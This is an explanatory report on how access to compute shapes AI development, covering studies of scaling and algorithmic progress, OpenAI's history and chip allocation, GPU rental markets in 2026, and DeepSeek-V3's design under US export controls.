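Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to stay ahead in AI without better access to compute. The regression can't establish that, because nobody assigned compute to developers at random. A developer usually saves its biggest training runs for designs that did well in trials, and gives them its best data and engineers, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the benefit of those other advantages. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post on training large models, argues that making a model bigger improves it only with very careful engineering, which is why the field didn't discover the benefits of scale immediately. If so, a company that suddenly received OpenAI's chips might get much less out of them than OpenAI does.

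The equation could also understate the value of access, because it counts only the compute that went into the model. A developer with many chips can also run more trials and train larger teacher models. If these make its models better, the gain appears in the developer term or the remainder instead of the compute term. The regression therefore can't show whether access matters more or less than its estimate for compute suggests.

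The sample also excludes reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because the researchers had no data on how much compute that working uses. When they added back the ten reasoning models they had removed, training compute explained less of the progress among the top models, though it was still the largest factor. Most reasoning models came out after the sample ended, so the study describes a period when developers relied more on training alone.

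The researchers also used a second test, the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark called MATH. On this test, compute's share at the top was 75% at the start and 73% at the end, and shared progress was worth a factor of 11. Neither test measures whether a model is honest, how it treats users or whether it helps with dangerous requests. Two models with the same score can differ in all of these, so the study is evidence about who can build a capable model but not about how the model behaves.

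### Whether better algorithms also need scale

A developer short of chips could make up for some of the shortage with better algorithms, if they work as well for small models as for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most important algorithms worked less well for small models than for large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues began with an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this reduction came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch to the Transformer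 itself, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this size. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total stayed under 100 even with published estimates for changes they did not test.

They then tested whether the gains grow with scale, by training Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM was the standard recurrent network before the Transformer. For each design they fitted a curve to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

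loss = floor + A × C^(−p)

Here C is compute, the floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and p determines how quickly the rest shrinks. If the Transformer has a larger p than the LSTM, its saving in compute grows with the amount the LSTM uses:

saving = constant × C^(1 − p(LSTM) / p(Transformer))

The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of 2023, gives a factor of 352. The other change whose value grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens. An earlier rule had favoured parameters too heavily, an error that wasted more compute as models grew. By 2023, correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements bring the total reduction to a factor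 of about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it (in logarithms). The earlier figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as this total.

The comparison bears on whether the Transformer won only because it suited GPUs. It measures compute in operations rather than hours, so keeping a GPU busier doesn't improve the Transformer's result. The Transformer's growing lead therefore suggests that attention has advantages besides suiting GPUs. But the largest networks in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the factor of 352 applies at about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the LSTM's curve, and that better settings could improve that curve. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time learning how to scale LSTMs.

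If the result holds, developers with little compute gained less from a decade of better algorithms. They may also have trouble recognising the next important algorithm, because an idea that looks useless in a small trial may help only at scale. Access to compute would then affect which designs developers choose, as well as how good their models are.

The evidence doesn't show that newer improvements also depend on scale. Both of the large changes date from 2022 or earlier, and developers everywhere could read about them. Mertens and colleagues tested whether compute became more valuable over their three periods, as one would expect if recent progress had favoured large models. Their estimates rise slightly, but the increase is well within the range of chance. The two studies are not fully independent, because Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both. He also co-wrote the estimate of 22,000.

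### The dispute over diminishing returns

Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", has argued that extra compute improves models less and less. She asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and made the case more fully in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post on her essay, she found the same trend across two years of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. She attributes this to techniques that need little training compute, such as training a small model on a larger one's answers.

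But parameters are a poor measure of compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Falcon took about five times as much compute, though it has 22 times as many parameters. Mertens and colleagues estimate shared progress between the two models' release periods at nearly a factor of eight, which would more than cover the difference in compute. The comparison shows that large models go out of date quickly, but a larger model built with the same methods as Llama 3 8B might still have been better.

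Returns to compute have always diminished in one sense. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that halving a model's loss takes about a million times more compute. A curve of the kind above gives this figure if the floor is zero and p is 0.05, since 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or roughly a million. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note by the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that "diminishing returns" should mean that results have fallen below the known curve. The fact that small models beat older, larger ones can't show that results have fallen below it.

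The lower value of b for larger models in the 809-model study comes closer to supporting Hooker's argument, but each half of that comparison has only 61 models. The half with the larger models also includes the closed models, whose compute is estimated. If those estimates are too high, as GPT-4.5's seems to be, they make compute look less valuable than it was.

Hooker also argues that scaling curves predict loss reliably but not performance on real tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to test how well training compute predicts the upper limit of test scores. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed after developers' further training. They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On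 four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit.

These results suggest that compute predicts what a developer can achieve better than Hooker claims, at least on some tests. The advantage is modest, with an average error across all six tests of 2.2 percentage points using compute and 3.6 using a flat limit that ignored it. Zhang and colleagues also found that models with no further training after their main run often scored worse than others trained with less compute, which supports her view that results for individual models are irregular. Much of their data comes from the leaderboard that Hooker used, as did Mertens and colleagues.

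In an interview for *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026), Hooker predicted that most laboratories would not quadruple the size of their models each year, because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". Her company, Adaption Labs, is betting on smaller and more adaptable models, so she has a financial interest in being right. She also said that extra compute improves models more at inference than in training. If so, developers have less reason to attempt ever larger training runs, but they still need chips to serve their models.

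Limited funding could slow the growth of compute before the curves flatten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. According to the report, if revenue disappoints, companies would probably cut back and progress would depend more on algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues would expect algorithmic progress to slow too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that the gap in compute between rich and poor developers could then shrink.

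Whether a developer with less compute catches up also depends on how performance is measured, according to the same paper. For example, the equation from the 809-model study implies that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 19 points behind when its model scores 50%, but only five points behind when it scores 90%. Even at 90%, its model makes about twice as many mistakes as the leader's. If a job took 20 steps at these success rates and any mistake spoiled the result, the developer's model would succeed about 12% of the time and the leader's about 37%.

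## OpenAI: how the need for chips changed a company and its products

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Two of the founders initially planned to raise $100 million. By 2017 they thought they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, and in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money.

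Much of the evidence comes from one side of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI replied by publishing emails it had selected and partly blacked out. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* described the main release as an attempt to show OpenAI's side of the story. The emails are still useful because the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit.

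### What the founders expected chips to cost

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the three designers of AlexNet, told Musk in an email that progress depended mainly on ideas from top people. He wrote that large clusters of chips were well worth having but mattered less. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* during the lawsuit.

By June 2017 Sutskever had largely changed his mind. He explained that a big cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once but not finish a single large one any sooner, so universities could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to make hundreds of GPUs work together on one experiment, which could now be 100 times larger and take about the same time. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months.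 OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and Sutskever expected the full five-against-five game to need experiments at least ten times larger than the one-against-one version, which meant running fewer of them.

A month later he sent Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, a plan to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. Buying them would cost at most $12 million, and running them for a year would cost $5–6 million. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs. He also argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were testing, and if it takes less time, they switch to a bigger model. By this reasoning, the size of a laboratory's cluster determines the size of the models its researchers can usefully work on.

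The non-profit could probably have afforded the 5,000 GPUs. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, an earlier post by OpenAI (2024), it raised just under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. But Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year after that, to a total of perhaps $10 billion. In the same email, he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, so the email is better evidence of what the founders believed than of what AGI costs. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone.

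Brockman and Sutskever also discussed a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designs AI chips, and Sutskever thought exclusive access to its design would put OpenAI far ahead. In July 2017 Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit AI research and hardware company from 2018.

### Pay, control and profit

OpenAI (2019) announced the new company in *OpenAI LP*, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people". The non-profit's board kept control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect, and that some people therefore considered it a cap in name only.

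Musk's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of abandoning a charity for profit, and the emails give that explanation some support. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Sam Altman, the co-founder who now runs OpenAI, that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Pay also mattered, and in January 2018 Brockman wrote that it was almost the only reason OpenAI was losing people. A charity can pay good salaries but can't give its staff shares, and in its 2019 announcement OpenAI promised employees equity like a start-up's.

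The founders fought over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman refused because they feared this could give him sole control of an AGI. Brockman also had personal reasons. In private notes included in the court files, he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", according to 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*. Musk stopped funding OpenAI, proposed merging it into his car company Tesla, and left in February 2018.

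Yet nobody in these emails disputes the cost of computing. In December 2018, after he had left OpenAI and while he was predicting its failure, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed billions a year. He now has a strong reason to deny that a for-profit company was necessary, so his email is stronger evidence of the need for money than OpenAI's own statements. The price of chips is therefore the best explanation for why the founders wanted billions, though the quarrel over control explains why the money didn't come from Musk or Tesla.

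The need for chips did not determine the company's exact form. Brockman reported some appetite for donations among rich people and a "very large appetite" for investment, so OpenAI could have stayed a charity if it had accepted being smaller. Forming a company also made it easier to pay staff well and could make investors and employees rich. Because all these motives favoured forming a company, it is unclear from the emails whether the founders would have done so for the chips alone.

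### Microsoft's supercomputer and GPT-3

In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion the following July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft said the two companies would build a platform on Azure, its cloud service, for creating new AI technologies (Microsoft, 2019).

The need to pay for computing was already affecting what OpenAI planned to sell. In *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI*, OpenAI (2019) called building a product the most obvious way to cover its costs, but said doing so would mean changing its focus. It chose to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

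Microsoft then built OpenAI a supercomputer in six months. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*, it had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores. Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI had worked out what its "dream system" would look like and that Microsoft had been able to build it. Microsoft says OpenAI used the machine for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model OpenAI presented in May 2020.

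GPT-3 would have been impractical on the cluster OpenAI had in 2017. At two bytes each, its parameters fill 350 gigabytes, and the largest version of the Nvidia V100, the GPU that OpenAI used, held 32. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so by the usual formula it took

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

If each V100 sustained 3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second, about a quarter of its advertised speed, 10,000 of them could do this in 12 days, close to Sutskever's figure of 7 to 10 days. A cluster of 600 would need about 200 days.

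GPT-3 depended not only on chips but also on the decision by OpenAI's researchers to commit much of their computing to one very large model. Google had invented the Transformer and owned far more accelerators, but its researchers had not yet made that choice. When GPT-3 appeared, Google's largest published Transformer for text, T5, had 11 billion parameters.

OpenAI had planned to avoid products, but it began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Products helped pay for chips, but running them also required chips, and relying on a single supplier eventually became a limitation. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive supplier in exchange for a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity. It gave up that right too in October 2025, which left OpenAI free to divide its orders among rival cloud companies, although OpenAI also committed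 to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

OpenAI changed its legal form again in the same month. In December 2024 it had proposed ending the non-profit's control. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital round in history, and wanted more. Under the final arrangement, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control and holds ordinary shares, and profits are no longer capped. OpenAI again says it made the change to raise capital and keep talented staff. Altman gave another reason in a May 2025 letter, writing that capped profits made sense when one AGI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not when many were competing.

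### Dividing the chips inside a laboratory

A laboratory can use a chip to answer customers' questions, train the next model, run experiments or support safety research. Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, while an experiment may lead to a better model a year later, or to nothing. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took up most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. A manager who needs more capacity for a final training run can therefore postpone many of them, though this sets back later models somewhat.

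Safety research is at a disadvantage in this competition because it rarely brings in revenue directly. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

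The wording of the promise makes it hard to say how many chips OpenAI owed. It could mean a fifth of the 2023 chips at all times or a fifth of their output spread over four years, and "secured" might include chips on order. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that is about 20,000. By the end of 2025, this was little more than 1% of OpenAI's capacity, but still enough to train a model like Llama 3 70B in about ten days. The shortage of chips forced OpenAI to turn somebody down, but its leaders decided whom, so if the report is right, OpenAI's priorities had at least as much to do with the broken promise as the shortage did.

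### The end of Sora

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its app for generating videos. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and September for the service that other companies' software used. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a reprint of an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI decided to close Sora partly to free computing capacity for coding and business products built on a new model code-named Spud, though the article does not identify its source for this motive. Speaking about the shortage generally, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the company was making "very tough trades" over projects it lacked the compute to pursue. Traffic from businesses and developers had grown from 6 billion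 tokens a minute in October to 15 billion in late March.

Sora is the clearest case of a chip shortage helping to end a product, but the shortage did not force OpenAI to end it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, also from April, names Google's image generator Nano Banana and the Chinese video generator Seedance among the main sources of new demand for chips early in 2026. Their developers were expanding image and video generation while OpenAI was giving it up in the same market. OpenAI presumably expected more money from programmers and businesses than from people making videos. With enough chips it could have served both, unless Sora was losing too much money to be worth running at all.

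Other companies kept their products but rationed them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened its limits on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, and one customer complained that he hit a limit in 45 minutes that he had not reached in weeks. Its service for developers was available 98.95% of the time over 90 days, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. The 99.99% that cloud companies typically promise would allow 13 minutes. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI's because of the outages. The Decoder reports that GitHub, Windsurf and OpenAI also introduced new limits or charges, mostly for agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and use far more tokens than a chat.

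### Google: plenty of chips and still not enough

Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, yet its researchers also compete for chips. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026 reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what happened to Noam Shazeer, one of the designers of the Transformer. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back from his own start-up. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. The article does not say that the cut made him leave, and OpenAI may have offered him other things he wanted.

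The article relies on unnamed sources for its account of how Google divides up its chips. They said Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal process to give more chips to projects he considers important. They also said Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how few went to long-term research. The complaint is plausible, since such research is easy to postpone when customers are waiting.

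Google has had conflicts like this before. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that DeepMind allotted each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. He had also heard that heavy use at Google Brain reduced everyone's quotas at DeepMind. This was second-hand gossip from a competitor, but the newer report describes a similar problem. Adding chips doesn't end the competition within a company, because researchers then plan bigger experiments and customers use more.

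### Start-ups and the three-year lease

A small company has no fleet of chips to allocate and must rent whatever it can find. Earlier in the boom, it could rent a cluster from a company such as Amazon without a long commitment. By October 2026, cloud providers were demanding multi-year contracts with upfront payments, often as high as 30%, and sometimes a guarantor. CoreWeave, a large cloud company that specialises in AI, had raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and begun asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

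Cloud companies borrow heavily to buy chips. SemiAnalysis explains that a long contract helps them borrow on good terms, because the lender can see where the repayments will come from. It adds that a few big deals take less effort to sell than dozens of small ones. Leading AI laboratories sign most of the four- and five-year contracts, often for tens of thousands of GPUs at a time. In early 2026 they were also renewing leases on their old H100s, which kept those chips from reaching smaller customers. SemiAnalysis has an interest here, since it helps buyers and sellers of GPU time find each other.

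Long contracts are a problem for anyone who needs chips only briefly. In 2025 a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract, according to a person familiar with the firm. That many H100s would supply about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in two months, roughly four-fifths of the computation used to train GPT-3. The table's price for that time is based on $2.35 per GPU-hour, SemiAnalysis' figure for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026.

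| 120 H100s at $2.35 an hour | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two months | $0.4 million |
| One year | $2.5 million |
| Three years | $7.4 million |
| 30% of the three-year cost, up front | $2.2 million |

The down payment alone would be more than five times the cost of the computing the start-up needed. A two-month lease would normally cost more per hour than a one-year lease, but its total cost would still be less than the down payment. Y Combinator opened a shared cluster for its start-ups in July 2026, and other investors now reserve chips or guarantee contracts for the companies they back.

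Signing a contract doesn't guarantee the chips either. Arcee, which develops open-weight models, lost a deal for money and computing capacity when its partner's data centre ran late. A start-up must also guess how much capacity it will need, and one investor warned that buying too much could bankrupt it, while buying too little could limit its growth. These cases show that access to chips affects who can try to build a model. They are weaker evidence about what the shortage prevented, because the article does not describe what most of these companies would have built.

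### Anthropic rents from a rival

Anthropic was short of chips in early 2026 because its revenue had more than tripled in a few months, faster than anyone could build data centres for it. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that its co-founder Tom Brown visited Musk's AI company in late March to arrange a lease. They also said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Meta for capacity, and that Meta debated the request and declined for the time being.

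In May Anthropic agreed to lease the Colossus data centres from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI laboratory. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* takes the terms from SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, unless either side ends the lease early with 90 days' notice. Colossus 1 draws about 300 megawatts, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

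Almost at once, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool Claude Code, ended the peak-hour reductions and raised the limits for developers using its Opus models. That Anthropic eased the limits when it got more chips is good evidence that a lack of chips had caused them. The change affected how much people could use Claude, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Claude's answers changed.

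SpaceX had practical reasons to help a competitor. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that Colossus 1 was poorly suited to training because it contains several types of GPU. In training, the fast chips would have to wait for the slow ones, but in inference each group of chips can serve its own users at its own speed. The headline's claim that Colossus 1 "couldn't be used" to train Musk's model Grok seems too strong, since the article also calls it Grok's original cluster. SpaceX also needed money. Its AI business had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Russian business site Инк.

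The arrangement leaves Anthropic exposed to a competitor's decisions. Musk had called Anthropic a threat to Western civilisation as recently as February. After the deal, he described the arrangement as a 180-day lease, followed by a 90-day notice period, and said SpaceX might take the capacity back if computing became much scarcer, though not suddenly. But SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. According to *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter and was due to pay it $3.1 billion a month from December. Google was paying SpaceX $920 million a month, despite having an enormous computing fleet of its own.

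### The fall in rents in November 2026

GPU rents rose for most of 2026. Between January and October, the price of renting an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, went up 160%, and the newer B200 went up 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the price tracker Ornn. Some rents began to fall in November. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, also using Ornn's figures, that rents fell 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 from their peaks early that month. SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12.

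There is less evidence on longer contracts. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese report that draws on The Information, cites an unnamed executive who said that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had dropped by 30–40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, the head of Featherless AI, said he had just agreed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. NOWnews also mentions a slight rebound in the last days of the month.

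These falls were small compared with the earlier rise. If rents in early November were at least as high as in October, renting an H200 or a B200 still cost about twice as much at the end of the month as in January. But chips had become easier to find. In April, SemiAnalysis had reported that all types of GPU were sold out for immediate hire. At one trading event in November, 59% of participants wanted to get rid of GPU contracts and 23% wanted to buy them.

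The shortage probably created some of this surplus. Companies feared being unable to get capacity later, so they signed long contracts for more than they needed and were left paying for idle chips. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups had overcommitted (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Weaker spending may have contributed too. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, following Axios, reported in *AI* (2026) that customers' spending on AI was slowing sharply because token prices had collapsed, even though customers were using more tokens.

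Large clusters may still be scarce. Musk said rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising for big clusters with the fast links that training requires. He was selling both, which is a reason for caution about his claim. Anthropic executives told analysts that the lease would not continue beyond mid-2027, but Musk said Anthropic would very probably want much more. SemiAnalysis thought Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and Parekh restated this as a claim that it won't.

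By early December the main price indices were fairly stable again, according to *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* in the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網. That stability suggests that the chips may have been held by the wrong companies rather than too numerous. But the indices rely mostly on specialised cloud companies and barely cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply far more of the market. The fall in prices therefore helps start-ups more than it helps a laboratory planning a large training run, and even for start-ups the savings were limited. At SpaceX's reduced price, 120 Blackwell GPUs for two months would cost about $1.8 to $2.1 million, at least four times as much as the same number of H100 hours at March's contract price, though each Blackwell chip does considerably more work in an hour.

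## DeepSeek-V3: a model designed around restricted chips

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's best GPUs to China. Chinese companies could then not buy them at any price, while American companies that ran short of chips could usually get more by paying more or waiting. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with the restrictions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) claims results comparable to those of leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is one of the more informative cases because DeepSeek's own success did not cause the restrictions.

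### The export controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- it exchanges data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding both directions together
- the number of bits in each operation, multiplied by the trillions of operations it can do in a second, comes to 4,800 or more

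The office said it would presume against granting most licences. Nvidia's A100, its best GPU before the H100, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its links carry 600 gigabytes a second. Its score is 16 × 312 = 4,992. The thresholds were just low enough to cover the A100. The H100 scores about 15,800, and its links carry 900 gigabytes a second.

The export rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep selling fast chips in China if it slowed their links. It first did this with the A100, and called the slower version the A800. A spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. The H800 followed in March 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers,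 reports that the H800's NVLink, which connects GPUs in the same machine, runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly for AI. Nvidia didn't slow its other arithmetic. Simpson Thacher (2023), a law firm, notes that the chips made for China had slower links but the same peak processing performance.

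US officials came to think such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 they dropped the condition about links. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its arithmetic score was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with at least 5.92 per square millimetre of chip. CSET thinks officials worried that buyers would combine large numbers of weaker chips. Lowering the threshold to 1,600 without the density condition would have dealt with that, but it would also have covered discontinued chips and gaming cards.

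The H800 has about the same arithmetic score as the H100, so the new rule covered it however slow its links were. Nvidia (2023) listed it among the affected chips in a filing on 17 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set an effective date of 17 November, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October that the rule applied to the H800 immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). By then Nvidia had been able to sell the H800 in China for about seven months, and DeepSeek probably bought its chips in that time. Rhodium Group, in *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), read the rule as a warning to chip companies not to bother designing another fast chip for China. CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back on less advanced chips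 and ones they had already imported, and pointed out that they could still rent better chips from foreign cloud companies.

### Sending each token to a few experts

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about an eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters for each token. In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced one large sub-network with 256 small ones, called experts. For each token, the layer calculates a score for every expert, selects the eight with the highest scores, and adds their outputs together, weighted by score. Another expert processes every token.

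The main training run took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. At the same computing speed, training a model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken about two years and eight months.

If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the GPUs that hold those experts fall behind and the others have to wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on adding a correction to each expert's score. It lowered the correction slightly whenever the expert had received too many tokens and raised it slightly when the expert had received too few. The correction affects which experts process a token but not how much weight their outputs get.

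Moving the data is a bigger problem. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over eight machines with eight GPUs each, so every machine held 32 experts. Inside a machine, the H800's NVLink carries 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, or about 160 in practice. InfiniBand, the network between the machines, carries only 50 gigabytes a second for each GPU.

DeepSeek reduced traffic between machines by sending only one copy of a token's data to each machine, even when several of the token's eight chosen experts are there. The GPU that receives the copy passes it on over NVLink, which is faster than the InfiniBand network between machines. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four machines. Zhao and colleagues explain the saving with an example like the following. A token's data consist of 7,168 numbers, so at one byte each, a copy takes about 0.14 microseconds to cross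 InfiniBand. If the eight experts were in eight different machines, sending the data would take eight times that long. The four-machine limit at least halves this time.

| Method | Copies sent over InfiniBand | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for each expert | 8 | 8t |
| One copy for each machine, experts chosen at random | 5.3 on average | 5.3t |
| One copy for each machine, at most four machines | at most 4 | at most 4t |

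The average of 5.3 is for eight experts picked at random from the 256. The table does not account for the chance that some of those experts are on the machine that already holds the token.

To apply the limit, the model adds up the two highest expert scores on each machine and keeps the four machines with the highest totals. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts from those four. A token can therefore miss one of its highest-scoring experts because that expert is on a machine that was not kept.

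The layout of DeepSeek's cluster therefore affected the model as well as the speed of training, much as the two GPUs affected what AlexNet learned. Even on a single large machine, the released model still divides its experts into eight groups and uses at most four of those groups for each token. The effect on its answers is probably small. Zhao and colleagues say they first tested on smaller models how much each such technique, including the routing, reduced accuracy.

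### Saving memory and rounding to 8 bits

A Transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token while it writes. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention components in each layer, and a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each would come to 32,768 numbers per token. The model instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and another 64 numbers for the token's position. With two bytes per number, the total for all the layers is

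(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

Compression reduces the memory DeepSeek-V3 needs per token by a factor of about 57. Other developers also save memory, but less. According to Zhao and colleagues, the largest Llama 3.1 model needs 516 kilobytes per token, even though groups of its components share their stored results. For a text of 128,000 tokens, Llama needs 66 gigabytes and DeepSeek-V3 needs 9, so the same GPUs can hold many more conversations at once with DeepSeek-V3.

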